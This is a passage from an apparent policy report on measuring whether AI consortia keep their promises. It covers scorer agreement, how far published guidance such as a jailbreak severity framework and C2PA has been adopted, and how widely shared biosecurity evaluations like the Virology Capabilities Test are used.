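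This design is useful because it gives each member a separate mark on a joint promise. In averages that Kirton published when Russia was still a member, the group as a whole scored +0.49, Britain +0.66 and Russia +0.24. The same approach would suit a consortium promise that each member has to carry out, such as sharing information about dangerous capabilities, but not one that only the central staff can keep, such as publishing a benchmark.

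Members with very different records can have the same average, however. A member that fully complied with ten commitments and had ten in progress would score +0.5, as would a member that complied with fifteen and ignored five. A body that never sets deadlines can also keep a commitment at "work in progress" for years, scoring zero instead of −1.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, had seven expert reviewers grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index covers 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Unlike Wang and colleagues, the Institute also used press reports and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Reviewers gave a letter grade for each area they covered and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged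 the areas to get each company's overall grade. Anthropic scored highest with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Experts can notice things that a checklist misses, such as a written safety framework with no clear procedure for stopping a release. But nobody outside the Future of Life Institute can see how much the seven experts disagreed, because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential. The grades also measure how good a company's practices are, not whether it kept its promises. A company that promised little and did a fair amount could get a better grade than one that promised a lot and did most of it. None of the 37 indicators covers what a consortium did. The written findings are more useful for a promise list. For example, the Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or cancelled pledges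 to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger limits.

In February 2024, twenty technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference against deceptive AI content in that year's elections, and others joined later. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, afterwards reviewed what the signatories had done about the accord's eight commitments. It presented the evidence in prose and did not calculate a score. Because the accord covered one year's elections, it had a natural cut-off date, which most consortium promises lack.

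A prose review can explain how two companies met the same commitment in different ways and point out where a company's self-reporting lacks detail. But a second team can't recalculate its findings or work out a rate of agreement. The accord was a pledge, so the review could show only what each signatory did, not what a joint body delivered.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two scorers will agree on some verdicts by luck. If both mark most promises as kept, they will often coincide even if neither has read the evidence. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

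κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Negative values mean less.

Suppose the Dosage League has made 20 promises, and Ana and Ben score them separately. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only three of the six verdicts.

| | Ben: kept | Ben: not kept | Ben: impossible to verify | Ana's total |
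|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: kept | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Ana: not kept | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Ana: impossible to verify | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben's total | 9 | 5 | 6 | 20 |

They agree on the diagonal, 8 + 4 + 3 = 15 promises, so observed agreement is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75.

Chance agreement depends on how often each scorer uses each verdict. Ana marks 10 of 20 promises as kept and Ben marks 9 of 20, so by chance both would choose "kept" for 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225 of the promises. The same calculation gives 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 for "not kept" and 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 for "impossible to verify". Chance agreement is the total of the three, 0.3625.

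Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.3625) ÷ (1 − 0.3625) = 0.3875 ÷ 0.6375, or about 0.61. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial, so Ana and Ben's agreement barely counts as substantial. With only 20 promises the estimate is very rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.9. Most consortia don't make enough promises for a precise kappa, which is a reason to pool several consortia in one test of the rubric.

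The table is often more informative than the number. All five of Ana and Ben's disagreements involve "impossible to verify". They never differ over whether something the League visibly did was enough. They should write a clearer rule for scoring the League's silence, then score the list again before they argue about individual rows.

Percentage agreement alone can overstate how well scorers agree. If Ana marks 18 of 20 promises as kept and Ben marks 19, but they disagree about which ones were broken, they agree on 17, or 85 percent. The agreement expected by chance is 86 percent, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is slightly below zero. Their scores give no evidence that they can identify the same broken promises. This is a risk with consortia because their easy promises, such as holding a workshop or naming a board, tend to outnumber the hard ones.

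Wang and colleagues describe their scorers' 75.6 percent agreement rate as "substantial agreement" but do not give a kappa in their account of the scoring. If each of the two scorers awarded points at about the final rate of 53 percent, chance agreement would be about 50 percent and kappa about 0.51, which is only moderate. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments. They also refined their criteria as disagreements came up, so the agreement rate partly reflects criteria that were still changing. A better test would be to finalize the criteria and then have two people who had no part in writing them do the scoring.

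A high kappa doesn't make the verdicts right. Two scorers who both believe every press release will agree perfectly.

### One list, two totals

Ana and Ben now discuss their five disagreements and settle on 9 promises kept, 5 not kept and 6 impossible to verify. What is the League's score?

If scorers count silence as failure, as they did for the White House commitments, the League kept 9 of 20 promises, or 45 percent. If they leave out the six promises they can't check, it kept 9 of 14, or 64 percent. The two scores differ by 19 points, although the League's conduct and the evidence are the same. If the League actually kept all six of the promises that can't be checked, the true score would be 15 of 20, or 75 percent.

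The second rule is easy to exploit. Suppose the League takes down the web pages that reveal its five failures, and a careless scorer moves those promises to "impossible to verify". The League would then have kept 9 of the 9 promises that anyone can check. Under the first rule, it would gain nothing by deleting the pages. But the first rule also lowers the score of a consortium that has good reason not to publish its security work.

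The best solution is to publish the count for each verdict and give the share of promises kept as a range, here from 45 to 75 percent. The range is wide because the League has told the public so little, and the League can narrow it by publishing evidence. An independent auditor with access to confidential work would also narrow it, without the League having to release the details. If a newspaper insists on a single number, 45 percent is more defensible, provided it is labeled "shown to be kept" and not "kept".

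### Trackers that organisations fill in themselves

Consortia can make checking easier by reporting on their own promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making commitments on what they did about each one. They praise a page where Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken. Such a page saves scorers a long search, though they still have to check the claims. Salesforce, for instance, cited its bug bounty as meeting the White House commitment but did not say that the bounty covered its AI systems, so it did not earn the point.

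The Partnership on AI is building a tracker for the whole field, the Global AI Progress Hub, which it announced on 6 July during a United Nations meeting on AI governance (Partnership on AI, 2026). Organisations submit their own entries on their actions, progress and outcomes. Early contributions came from BBC StoryWorks and from a series on AI for "middle powers" at New America, a think tank. The Partnership manages and hosts the Hub, and some of its partners help fund it. The public will not get access until spring 2027.

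Rebecca Finlay, the Partnership's chief executive, said the field has plenty of principles but lacks "a verified, shared baseline" of good practice. However, the Partnership does not describe anyone checking Hub entries before they go online, either in the announcement or on its anniversary page. For now, the Hub is best treated as a collection of leads that each need separate evidence.

Partnership on AI says a second initiative, an annual report called *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*, will assess whether the actions in the Hub are producing real-world results, with each edition building on the last. A working group of people from inside and outside the Partnership's community will guide the report's method and editorial direction. The Partnership calls the report independent, but whether it is will depend on details the Partnership has yet to publish, such as how many members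 come from outside, whether they can overrule the Partnership, and whether contributors can see or change findings about themselves before publication.

Even careful checking of the Hub's entries would miss unkept promises, because the Hub starts from actions rather than a list of promises. An organisation that made ten promises and kept three could submit only those three, and readers would not learn about the other seven even though every entry was accurate. The Partnership already has a better model in its 2026 transparency report on 13 AI developers. Two named authors reviewed more than 150 documents themselves for that report, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

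The Partnership also plans to have the Hub track follow-up to international summits. This could partly solve the problem if the Partnership first lists every summit commitment, with a blank space for each organisation that signed it. Any space still blank would show that the organisation's follow-up had not been reported. The Partnership could begin with its own commitments, including its promise to open the Hub in spring 2027, which gets a specificity grade of 2 and is not yet due.

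## Published standards and guidance: from document to adoption

A consortium that promised a guideline and then published one has kept its promise, even if nobody reads the guideline. To judge whether a document matters, a scorer needs to know what kind of document it is and who uses it. Strictly, a standard is a versioned specification precise enough for a third party to test whether something meets it. Most of what AI consortia publish falls well short of that definition, and scorers record how far short on a five-step scale.

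| Step | Kind of document | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discussion paper | A dated public text sets out a problem, options or suggested practices |
| 2 | Practice that members follow | Members have stated publicly, each in its own name, that they do what the text describes |
| 3 | Testable specification | The text has a version number, and outsiders who apply it to the same thing get the same result |
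| 4 | Formal standard | A recognised standards body, such as ISO or IEEE, has published the text as its own |
| 5 | Requirement | A law, regulation or contract names the text and obliges someone to follow it |

A document can reach a later step without passing an earlier one. For example, a hospital's contract might require chatbot makers to follow the Dosage League's guidance, which includes an instruction to "take care with children" that nobody can test. It's therefore better to record the result for every step, not just the highest one reached. For the second step, the scorer should also record how many members made the statement, because one company's habit doesn't show what the consortium's members generally do.

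The scale only shows how accurately a document can be called a "standard", not how good the document is. When methods change every few months, a frank discussion paper can help engineers more than a specification that locks in last year's test.

### The Frontier Model Forum's briefs and reports

In September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's publications page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports.

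| Year | Issue briefs | Technical reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 7 | 0 |
| 2025 | 4 | 4 |
| 2026, to September | 6 | 1 |

The total has stayed at seven or eight a year since 2024. Eight of the 18 briefs have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in their titles, which describes them fairly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), for example, warns that models may behave less safely outside English. It adds that nobody yet knows whether the models or the filters around them are at fault, so evaluators will need to test the two separately. This advice is useful for designing a test, but it belongs on the first step.

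The longer technical reports also leave a lot undecided. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) outlines current approaches but lists the question of which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable as unresolved. Two developers could both follow it and set different risk thresholds.

Some of the Frontier Model Forum's documents arguably reach the second step because they describe what members already do. The Forum's *Annual Report* presents the 2024 brief on security as a baseline account of how firms currently protect their models, and a 2025 brief on biological risks as an "emerging industry consensus" about when a model's abilities may call for more assessment or stronger safeguards. By contrast, the Forum calls a March 2025 brief "preliminary thinking". That brief sorts the results of biological safety tests into those to publish,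 those to share with trusted experts and those to keep private. It therefore stays at the first step until members start sorting their results this way.

The best evidence of common practice concerns frontier AI frameworks, which are companies' written policies for deciding when a model has become dangerous and what to do about it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every Forum member has published one that lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Anyone can check this in the companies' documents.

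The Forum's executive director wrote in the annual report that the Forum had "played a key role in pioneering" these frameworks. The dates suggest a smaller role, at least at the start. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, a month before the Forum announced its executive director. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, but the Forum did not publish its brief on what a framework should contain until November 2024. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs after the brief, in February 2025. However, all three had promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish a framework by the Paris summit that February. The Forum may well have influenced what those three companies wrote, and its staff may have advised members privately before the brief appeared. Comparing the brief with the later frameworks clause by clause would give a better idea of the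 Forum's influence than the annual report does.

None of the 23 documents appears to have become a formal standard or a legal requirement, though the Forum does take part in the process that could lead to either. It has sent five comments to the US government, including one on an outline for a testing standard by NIST, the national standards agency. NIST's slides for its 14 May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), have the same title as a brief the Forum had published two days earlier. The shared title shows contact between the two organisations, but showing adoption would require finding the Forum's definitions in a text that NIST issued as its own.

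### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

The Forum's best candidate for a testable specification is a later document, the Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats. It was out by 10 November 2026, when *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compared it to CVSS, the system security teams use to rate software flaws.

Some jailbreaks get a model to produce output of little practical use, while others could give an attacker dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum argues that without a common scale, organisations may rate the same jailbreak differently and fix minor problems before serious ones. Version 1.0 of the scale combines scores in four categories: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery.

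Anthropic proposed something very similar in a post about the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model. The post includes an "early draft" of a severity scale with four axes: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could find it. The scores add up to a provisional level from 0 to 4. The post is undated, but Anthropic wrote in it that no agreed framework existed, so it almost certainly came first. If so, the Forum deserves credit for getting competitors to work on a shared version, and Anthropic for much of the design.

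Anthropic's examples show how assessors could disagree. In one, a hypothetical jailbreak lets a model find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, in December 2021, when no other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Two assessors therefore have to agree on what other tools can do on the day of the rating, as well as on the jailbreak. Anthropic's draft also lets assessors raise the final level if they think the rubric understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

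The Forum plans to test whether assessors agree and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. Weighted kappa would be a fairer measure of agreement than plain kappa because severity ratings have an order, and the weighted version treats a gap of one level as a smaller disagreement than a gap of three. The assessors should come from several companies and at least one outside body. Until the Forum publishes figures like these, the framework meets only half of the test for step three, because it has a version number but nobody has shown that outsiders get the same result.

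The framework hasn't clearly reached step two either. Executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI praised it in the announcement, and several said their companies had helped to write it, but none said their company would use it to rate jailbreaks of its own models. The announcement had no statement from Meta, which was listed on the Forum's board in the last annual report. Better evidence would be ratings in the safety reports that companies publish with new models, or a bug bounty that bases its payments on the rating.

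Companies that adopt the framework agree on how to describe a problem. Its stated purpose is to make findings comparable and help teams set priorities, so a company could rate a jailbreak as severe and still take months to fix it.

### C2PA, a specification that files can fail

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has published a technical specification, which the AI consortia mostly have not done. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in 2021, and it published version 1.0 of the specification in January 2022. The specification defines a record that accompanies an image, video or sound file and describes where the file came from and how people have edited it.

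The record includes a digital signature and a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Checking software recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the record. If someone has altered the picture without updating the record, the codes don't match and the file fails the check. The software also checks whether the signature is valid and whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers. Two people who check the same file against the same list will get the same result, so the specification passes the test for step three.

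In 2025 C2PA added a conformance programme, which assesses products such as cameras and editing software against the specification. In September of that year, Google announced that the camera app on its Pixel 10 phones had qualified at the higher of the programme's two security levels. ISO has been working on an edition of the specification, ISO 22144, whose publication would take the text to step four.

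Conformance is still far from solving the problem that C2PA exists for, and even a perfectly testable specification can have little effect on what people see. An intact record doesn't make a picture truthful, since a photographer can sign a staged scene. Platforms can also remove or ignore the record. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video carrying such a record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that the video was not real.

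C2PA also had an easier job than the Forum. Software can check whether a file matches its hash, but no calculation can settle how dangerous a model is. Companies gain when other companies' software can read their files, while a strict safety threshold may delay a product. It would be unreasonable to expect the Forum to have a conformance programme for danger thresholds by now, but more reasonable to ask for one in areas that resemble C2PA's, such as the format of an incident report.

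The AI Alliance's draft specification for describing datasets could go the same way. The draft comes from the Alliance's Open Trusted Data Initiative, and its version numbers start at 0.1. It lists information that contributors should supply, such as the licence and origin of the data. Other people can check whether those entries are there, though not always whether they are true, so the draft is close to step three. The useful adoption figure would be the number of datasets outside the Alliance's own catalogue that follow the specification. The Alliance also has a guide to trust and safety that summarises other organisations' approaches, which is a discussion paper on this scale. Much of the Alliance's other output is code and benchmarks, which need different tests.

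### Do companies follow the Partnership on AI's guidance?

The Partnership on AI publishes more guidance than the other two. Its *Resource Library* has 17 entries for 2026 up to 7 October, while the Forum's list has seven briefs and reports up to September. Six of the 17 are wholly or partly case studies, including accounts of how unions in Italy and Ireland won protections from AI for workers. The Partnership also has a much larger staff.

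The Partnership on AI launched its synthetic media framework in February 2023. The framework covers realistic AI-made images, video and audio, with separate advice for the companies that build the tools, the people who create the material, and the publishers and platforms that distribute it. Meedan, a nonprofit that later signed up, listed ten launch supporters, including Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI and TikTok. Google, Meta and Microsoft also joined after the launch.

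Supporters of *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, a Partnership on AI framework, agreed to take part in a "community of practice" and to contribute a case example or analysis every year, but they did not agree to be inspected. The Partnership rules out auditing or certifying anyone and tells readers to think of the framework as "a constitution, not a set of laws". The wording would also make an audit difficult. Builders should "make best efforts" to embed signs that their output is synthetic, and distributors should disclose synthetic content when they "confidently detect" it. A platform that makes little effort to detect synthetic content will therefore rarely have any to disclose. The framework names C2PA's specification as one way to embed the information, but supporters can choose another.

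The yearly case studies are the easiest commitment to check. By 2025, 18 organisations had submitted one, and the page for Partnership on AI's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025) lists a single case study for each. The ten launch supporters alone should have produced at least twenty by February 2025. In its annual report for 2025, the Partnership on AI described the studies from Google, Meedan and Code for Africa as the final round. Unless supporters sent in others that the Partnership didn't publish, they partly kept the commitment, submitting one case each before the series ended.

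The studies show some use of the framework. According to the Partnership, a dating app improved how it authenticated profiles, and a newsroom got better at fitting AI risks into its existing journalistic standards. These are supporters' own accounts, which the Partnership calls a "limited sample", and the organisations that volunteer are likely to be those with something good to report.

Supporters may also have influenced the guidance. In *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*, its submission to the Partnership on AI, Google favoured prominent labels where deception could do serious harm. But it warned that labels showing only whether someone used AI can make it harder for people to judge what to trust. In its 2025 recommendations, the Partnership similarly advised against relying on yes-or-no labels. Google may have persuaded the Partnership, or both may have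 learned from the same research. Either way, Google's agreement with that advice should not count as adoption.

The Partnership published its other main framework, on releasing foundation models, in 2023. Foundation models are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that developers adapt to many uses. After a public comment period, the Partnership added advice for companies that adapt, host or build on other companies' models (Partnership on AI, *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, 2024).

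*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the Partnership on AI, has a website where a developer picks one of three types of model and one of four types of release and gets a list of practices, divided into minimum practices and more ambitious ones. Some of the minimums are precise enough to test. For instance, developers should pay data labelers more than the local living wage, which an auditor with access to payrolls could check. Others, such as cybersecurity "aligned to the model's low generalized risk", are too vague to test. The framework as a whole is on the first step, though a few clauses could go into a specification as written.

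Unusually for a consortium, the Partnership has gone back to check what developers do. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, by Pratt and Tanjaya, examines how, as of November 2024, 12 developers documented the effects of their models after release. It covers four practices: sharing information on how people use the models, supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and misuse, and sharing user feedback. It divides these into 18 smaller processes and scores 17 of them.

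| Adoption in November 2024 | Number of processes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High (7 to 12 developers) | 2 | Explaining how users can give feedback |
| Medium (4 to 6) | 4 | Monitoring for incidents |
| Low (1 to 3, or partial adoption only) | 8 | Reporting usage by country, sector or purpose |
| None | 3 | Systematically reporting incidents to a third party |

Eleven of the 17 processes therefore had low adoption or none. Even "high" adoption could mean that five of the 12 developers did nothing, and the scores don't measure how well developers carried out a process. Pratt and Tanjaya found significant progress only where companies had a business reason to act, such as collecting feedback to train their models. Companies would probably have done those things anyway, so this progress may not be due to the guidance.

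Pratt and Tanjaya repeated the exercise for Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), with 13 developers and, according to AIhub, 19 processes. They rated how far a group of "practice leaders" and the rest of the field had progressed since 2025:

| Practice | Leaders | Rest of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Share usage information | Significant | Limited or moderate |
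| Support research on social effects | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Share user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The first row has two ratings for the rest of the field because the Partnership's summary page has two conflicting versions of the table. The Partnership should correct this, since one of the main things a reader would want to know is whether most developers made limited or moderate progress.

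The 2025 results cannot be subtracted from these either, because the earlier ratings measured how many developers did something, while the new ones measure progress, and the numbers of developers and processes have both changed. A developer could make significant progress from a very low base. The written findings are easier to interpret. The public now has more information than ever about how people use AI and what it might do to jobs. But the Partnership still found no way to tell how common harms and serious incidents are. Developers report child sexual abuse material, for example, but the prevalence of other misuse is unknown.

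An outside measurement looks less encouraging. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 to 40 in a year. The use and effects of models after release were among the weakest areas. The index changed its questions and added companies between editions, so part of the fall reflects a harder test, and it covers much more than the Partnership's four practices. Still, anyone who cites "significant" progress should also cite this figure.

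The 2026 report could say more about the Partnership's influence by comparing partners with non-partners. Seven of the 13 developers were on the Partnership's list of partners for 2025: the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other six were Alibaba, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Mistral and Stability AI. If partners had adopted more of the 19 processes than non-partners, that would be weak evidence that the guidance had an effect, since partners also differ in size and wealth. If they hadn't, it would be hard to argue that membership makes a difference. In the 2025 report, Pratt and Tanjaya recommended that others build on an example of usage reporting from Anthropic, which was not a partner.

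### How to measure adoption

Citations are the quickest evidence to collect, but also the easiest to overrate. The Partnership advertises its 2025 progress report as "cited in a NIST report" and also lists its work on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A footnote shows that an official found a document useful, but the document would reach the fifth step if a clause required companies to follow it. Scorers should record where each citation appears and what it requires anyone to do. For contributions to a text like the EU code, they can compare drafts from before and after the consortium commented and look for its wording.

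In July 2026 the Partnership published its newest guidance, which recommends what companies should disclose about AI, so its adoption can be tracked from the beginning. The groundwork for it, Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025), was meant to help apply established international reporting standards to AI. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) have since argued publicly for a more strategic approach to disclosure in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*. Wallace works for the Partnership and Allison-Hope is a consultant to it, so their article counts as promotion. Adoption could be measured by counting the companies whose 2027 annual reports follow the recommendations.

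Lists of named adopters are better evidence of adoption than citations, provided someone checks them. A scorer can choose a few names at random, pick one practice from the document, and look for it in each adopter's product. The Washington Post's upload test is a good model because it needed no cooperation from the platforms. Conformance tests are better still, but the number of products that passed means little without knowing how many failed and how many could have applied.

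Whether companies would have acted anyway is the hardest thing to establish. Suppose the Dosage League recommends that chatbots ask a patient's age before suggesting a dose. A year later, eight of ten chatbots do so, and the League announces 80 percent adoption. But six of them already asked before the League published anything, so its recommendation can explain at most two. If another safety feature that the League never mentioned also spread from six chatbots to eight that year, even those two may have changed for other reasons.

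In *Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard-Setting Organizations* (2008), Marc Rysman and Timothy Simcoe studied patents that companies had disclosed to four standards bodies, using citations from later patents to measure each technology's importance. The disclosed patents received far more citations than comparable ones, and over a longer period. Because standards bodies might simply be good at picking technology that is already important, Rysman and Simcoe also looked at the timing, and found that citations increased after disclosure. They concluded that the bodies select important technologies and may also add to their importance. Whether they add to it remains uncertain, because companies might disclose a patent just when they expect the technology to become more important.

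The same comparison works for AI consortia, although they publish practices instead of patents. For each practice in a document, a scorer can record when each company started it, whether before or after publication, and do the same for similar practices that the document left out. The Forum's brief on frontier frameworks would score badly on this test, because three of the Forum's four founders already had a framework when the brief appeared. Any spread of the jailbreak ratings to other companies will be easier to see, because there was little common practice before November 2026 apart from Anthropic's draft.

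Slow progress towards a formal standard doesn't always mean failure. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), Simcoe examined the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards and decides by rough consensus. The task force took longer and longer to produce standards between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a business. Simcoe compared proposals meant to become standards with other documents from the same organisation that were not. Where more of the participants came from companies, the standards took longer, but the other documents did not. He concluded that much of the slowdown came from conflicts over who would gain from the choice of standard.

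The Forum's briefs resemble the documents without standards status. Members can agree on a "preliminary taxonomy" fairly quickly because they lose nothing if a rival prefers different categories. They have more reason to fight over a specification that ranks one company's safeguards below another's. If the Forum moves toward such specifications, it will probably publish less, and a scorer who only counts documents will record a decline.

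## Shared evaluations and software: released, maintained and used

Tests and software leave clearer traces of use than documents do, because a company that runs a test gets a score it can publish. A shared evaluation is a test of AI models that several companies can run and get comparable results. If five companies each write their own test of drug advice, nobody can tell whose chatbot is safest. A good test written by one of them doesn't solve this if the company keeps it private, because nobody else can run it on the other four chatbots.

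Four checks, in this order, show how far a test has got:

1. Can an outsider get the test, or apply for it?
2. Have at least two companies run it? A run by the test's own author counts only if the company gave access to its model for that purpose.
3. Do the results appear in model documentation, meaning the system cards, model cards and safety reports that companies publish with new models?
4. Is someone still maintaining it, by correcting faulty questions, answering requests for access and running it on new models?

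A test can pass all four and still not meet the definition, because companies may run it differently and get scores that aren't comparable.

### Tests that should stay restricted

One good reason not to publish a test of dangerous knowledge is that the questions might help someone do harm. Another, which applies to harmless tests too, is that later models might be trained on the questions and could then score well from memory.

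Restricted access is normal in biosecurity. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), for example, restricts access to its full set of 107 evaluations. Its developers call this accepted research practice, and they put two paired examples online so that anyone can see what the tasks look like.

A scorer should pass a restricted test on the first check if its owner says who may apply and at least one applicant from outside the consortium has been given access. It also helps if the owner publishes sample questions and explains the scoring. A test that only members can use fails, however good the reasons, because outsiders can't check the members' results. It's best to record access as "open", "by application", "members only" or "none" instead of yes or no. The number of refused applications would also be useful, but owners seldom publish it.

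### The library the Forum promised

In July 2023 the Frontier Model Forum's founders promised a public library of evaluations and benchmarks within about a year. There is no sign of one on the Forum's publications page or in its 2025 annual report. On its homepage in August 2026, the Forum said research would help "enable independent, standardized evaluations", which it hopes others will carry out.

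The closest thing to a shared evaluation that the Forum has published is a December 2024 brief that sorts biological safety tests into types. The brief helps readers discuss tests but doesn't include one they can run.

The verdict is "not kept". Secrecy is a weak excuse, because a library can list confidential tests without releasing them. One web page with each test's name, author and rules for access would have largely kept the promise. The annual report comes closest to this, with half a page each on two tests from the AI Safety Fund, one of which was not yet available. Two entries in a PDF are hard to describe as a library, though a generous scorer might call the promise "partly kept".

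### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is the better known of the two tests. It has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, and many include photographs or microscope images. SecureBio chose methods that could serve both medicine and weapons, and left out openly hazardous material. In the strictest form, a model must pick every true statement and no false ones. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent, according to eWeek.

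VCT passes the first check because its questions can be obtained by application. The Frontier Model Forum says they are available to safety teams, regulators and academics who work on biological risks from AI. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio also licenses its evaluations to several AI companies.

The test also passes the second and third checks. Anthropic reports a result in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 and says major labs share the test through the Forum. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* also include results. In April 2026 OpenAI let SecureBio run the test on GPT-5.5 before release. *RSP Evaluations*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's documentation, gives a score for Claude Mythos Preview.

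| Model | Who ran the test | Score | How they ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 47.7% | Strictest scoring, best of several versions of the model, search tools allowed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | Shown in a chart | Answer choices shuffled, each question asked several times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 57.4% | Not stated in the summary |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | SecureBio | 52.0% | Average of at least ten runs, content filter off |
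| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 67.4% | "Accuracy", with safeguards off |

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also includes VCT results. Neither Reflection AI nor xAI was listed on the Forum's board in its last annual report, so the test has spread beyond the companies that helped pay for it. This is the best evidence of adoption for anything connected with the Forum.

The scores in the table are much less comparable than they look. Grok 4.6 is 15 points ahead of GPT-5.5, which had the highest score of any model SecureBio had tested by April. Grok came out some months later and may be better at virology. But xAI doesn't say which form of scoring it used, and Anthropic describes the one it used as the hardest of several. Until xAI says more, its figure shows little except that it ran the test. The figure is also easy to confuse with the next entry in xAI's card, an internal test called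 "Biosecurity VCT", on which Grok got 47.8 percent.

Reflection AI reported different figures again. It used only the questions without images and gave the size of the full test as 279 questions instead of 322. It may have had another version of the test or counted the questions differently. A record of a shared evaluation should therefore give the version and the number of questions next to every score.

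Refusals can also distort results. They cause few problems on VCT, where GPT-5.5 refused no questions, but Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of a related SecureBio test on especially dangerous pathogens. Counting refusals as wrong answers understates a cautious model's ability, while leaving them out makes the result depend on the few questions the model answered. Anthropic avoids this problem by testing versions of its models without the usual safeguards.

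Companies often leave out details like these. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and a Google DeepMind model from the same spring, and identifies where each developer could have said more about its biology and chemistry tests.

VCT is well maintained and still used. SecureBio keeps a public dashboard of VCT scores for models from nine companies. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, VCT was one of the three most common public benchmarks in the biological risk sections of model cards, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a section on it.

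VCT can still rank models, but it no longer works as a warning that a model has reached expert level, because the leading models passed that level some time ago. Anthropic treats the experts' score of 22.1 percent as its threshold for concern, and Opus 4.5 scored more than twice that. GPT-5.5 beat every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio has built harder tests, including some in which an AI agent must carry out a task instead of answering questions. Retiring a test can also be part of good maintenance. Google DeepMind dropped several of its cybersecurity tests because they added little to its main benchmark.

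### The bacterial benchmark and a trial in a real laboratory

For the fund's other test, Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts covering the steps an attacker using bacteria would have to take. At the end of 2025, the Forum said it would release the prompts and related papers after an information hazard review, a check on whether publishing them could help an attacker.

The developers have described the work in three papers. For the last, they ran the prompts through one frontier model and had people assess its answers. This was the developers' own pilot, so it doesn't meet the second check. Neither Anthropic's list of biology tests for Opus 4.5 nor xAI's for Grok 4.6 includes the benchmark. There is no public page where outsiders can apply for access.

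*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) describes the bacterial benchmark framework as an important step towards more realistic threat scenarios, but for its own comparison it uses WMDP, an older public benchmark, as the most standard choice. A citation count would make this look like a success for the bacterial benchmark, even though the paper didn't use it.

On current evidence, it fails the first three checks and has been used too little to judge the fourth. This could change quickly if the safety review ends well. If the review finds real hazards and the Forum keeps the prompts private, that would also be a respectable outcome, but the Forum should say so. A year seems long enough to wait before asking for an update on the "pending" status.

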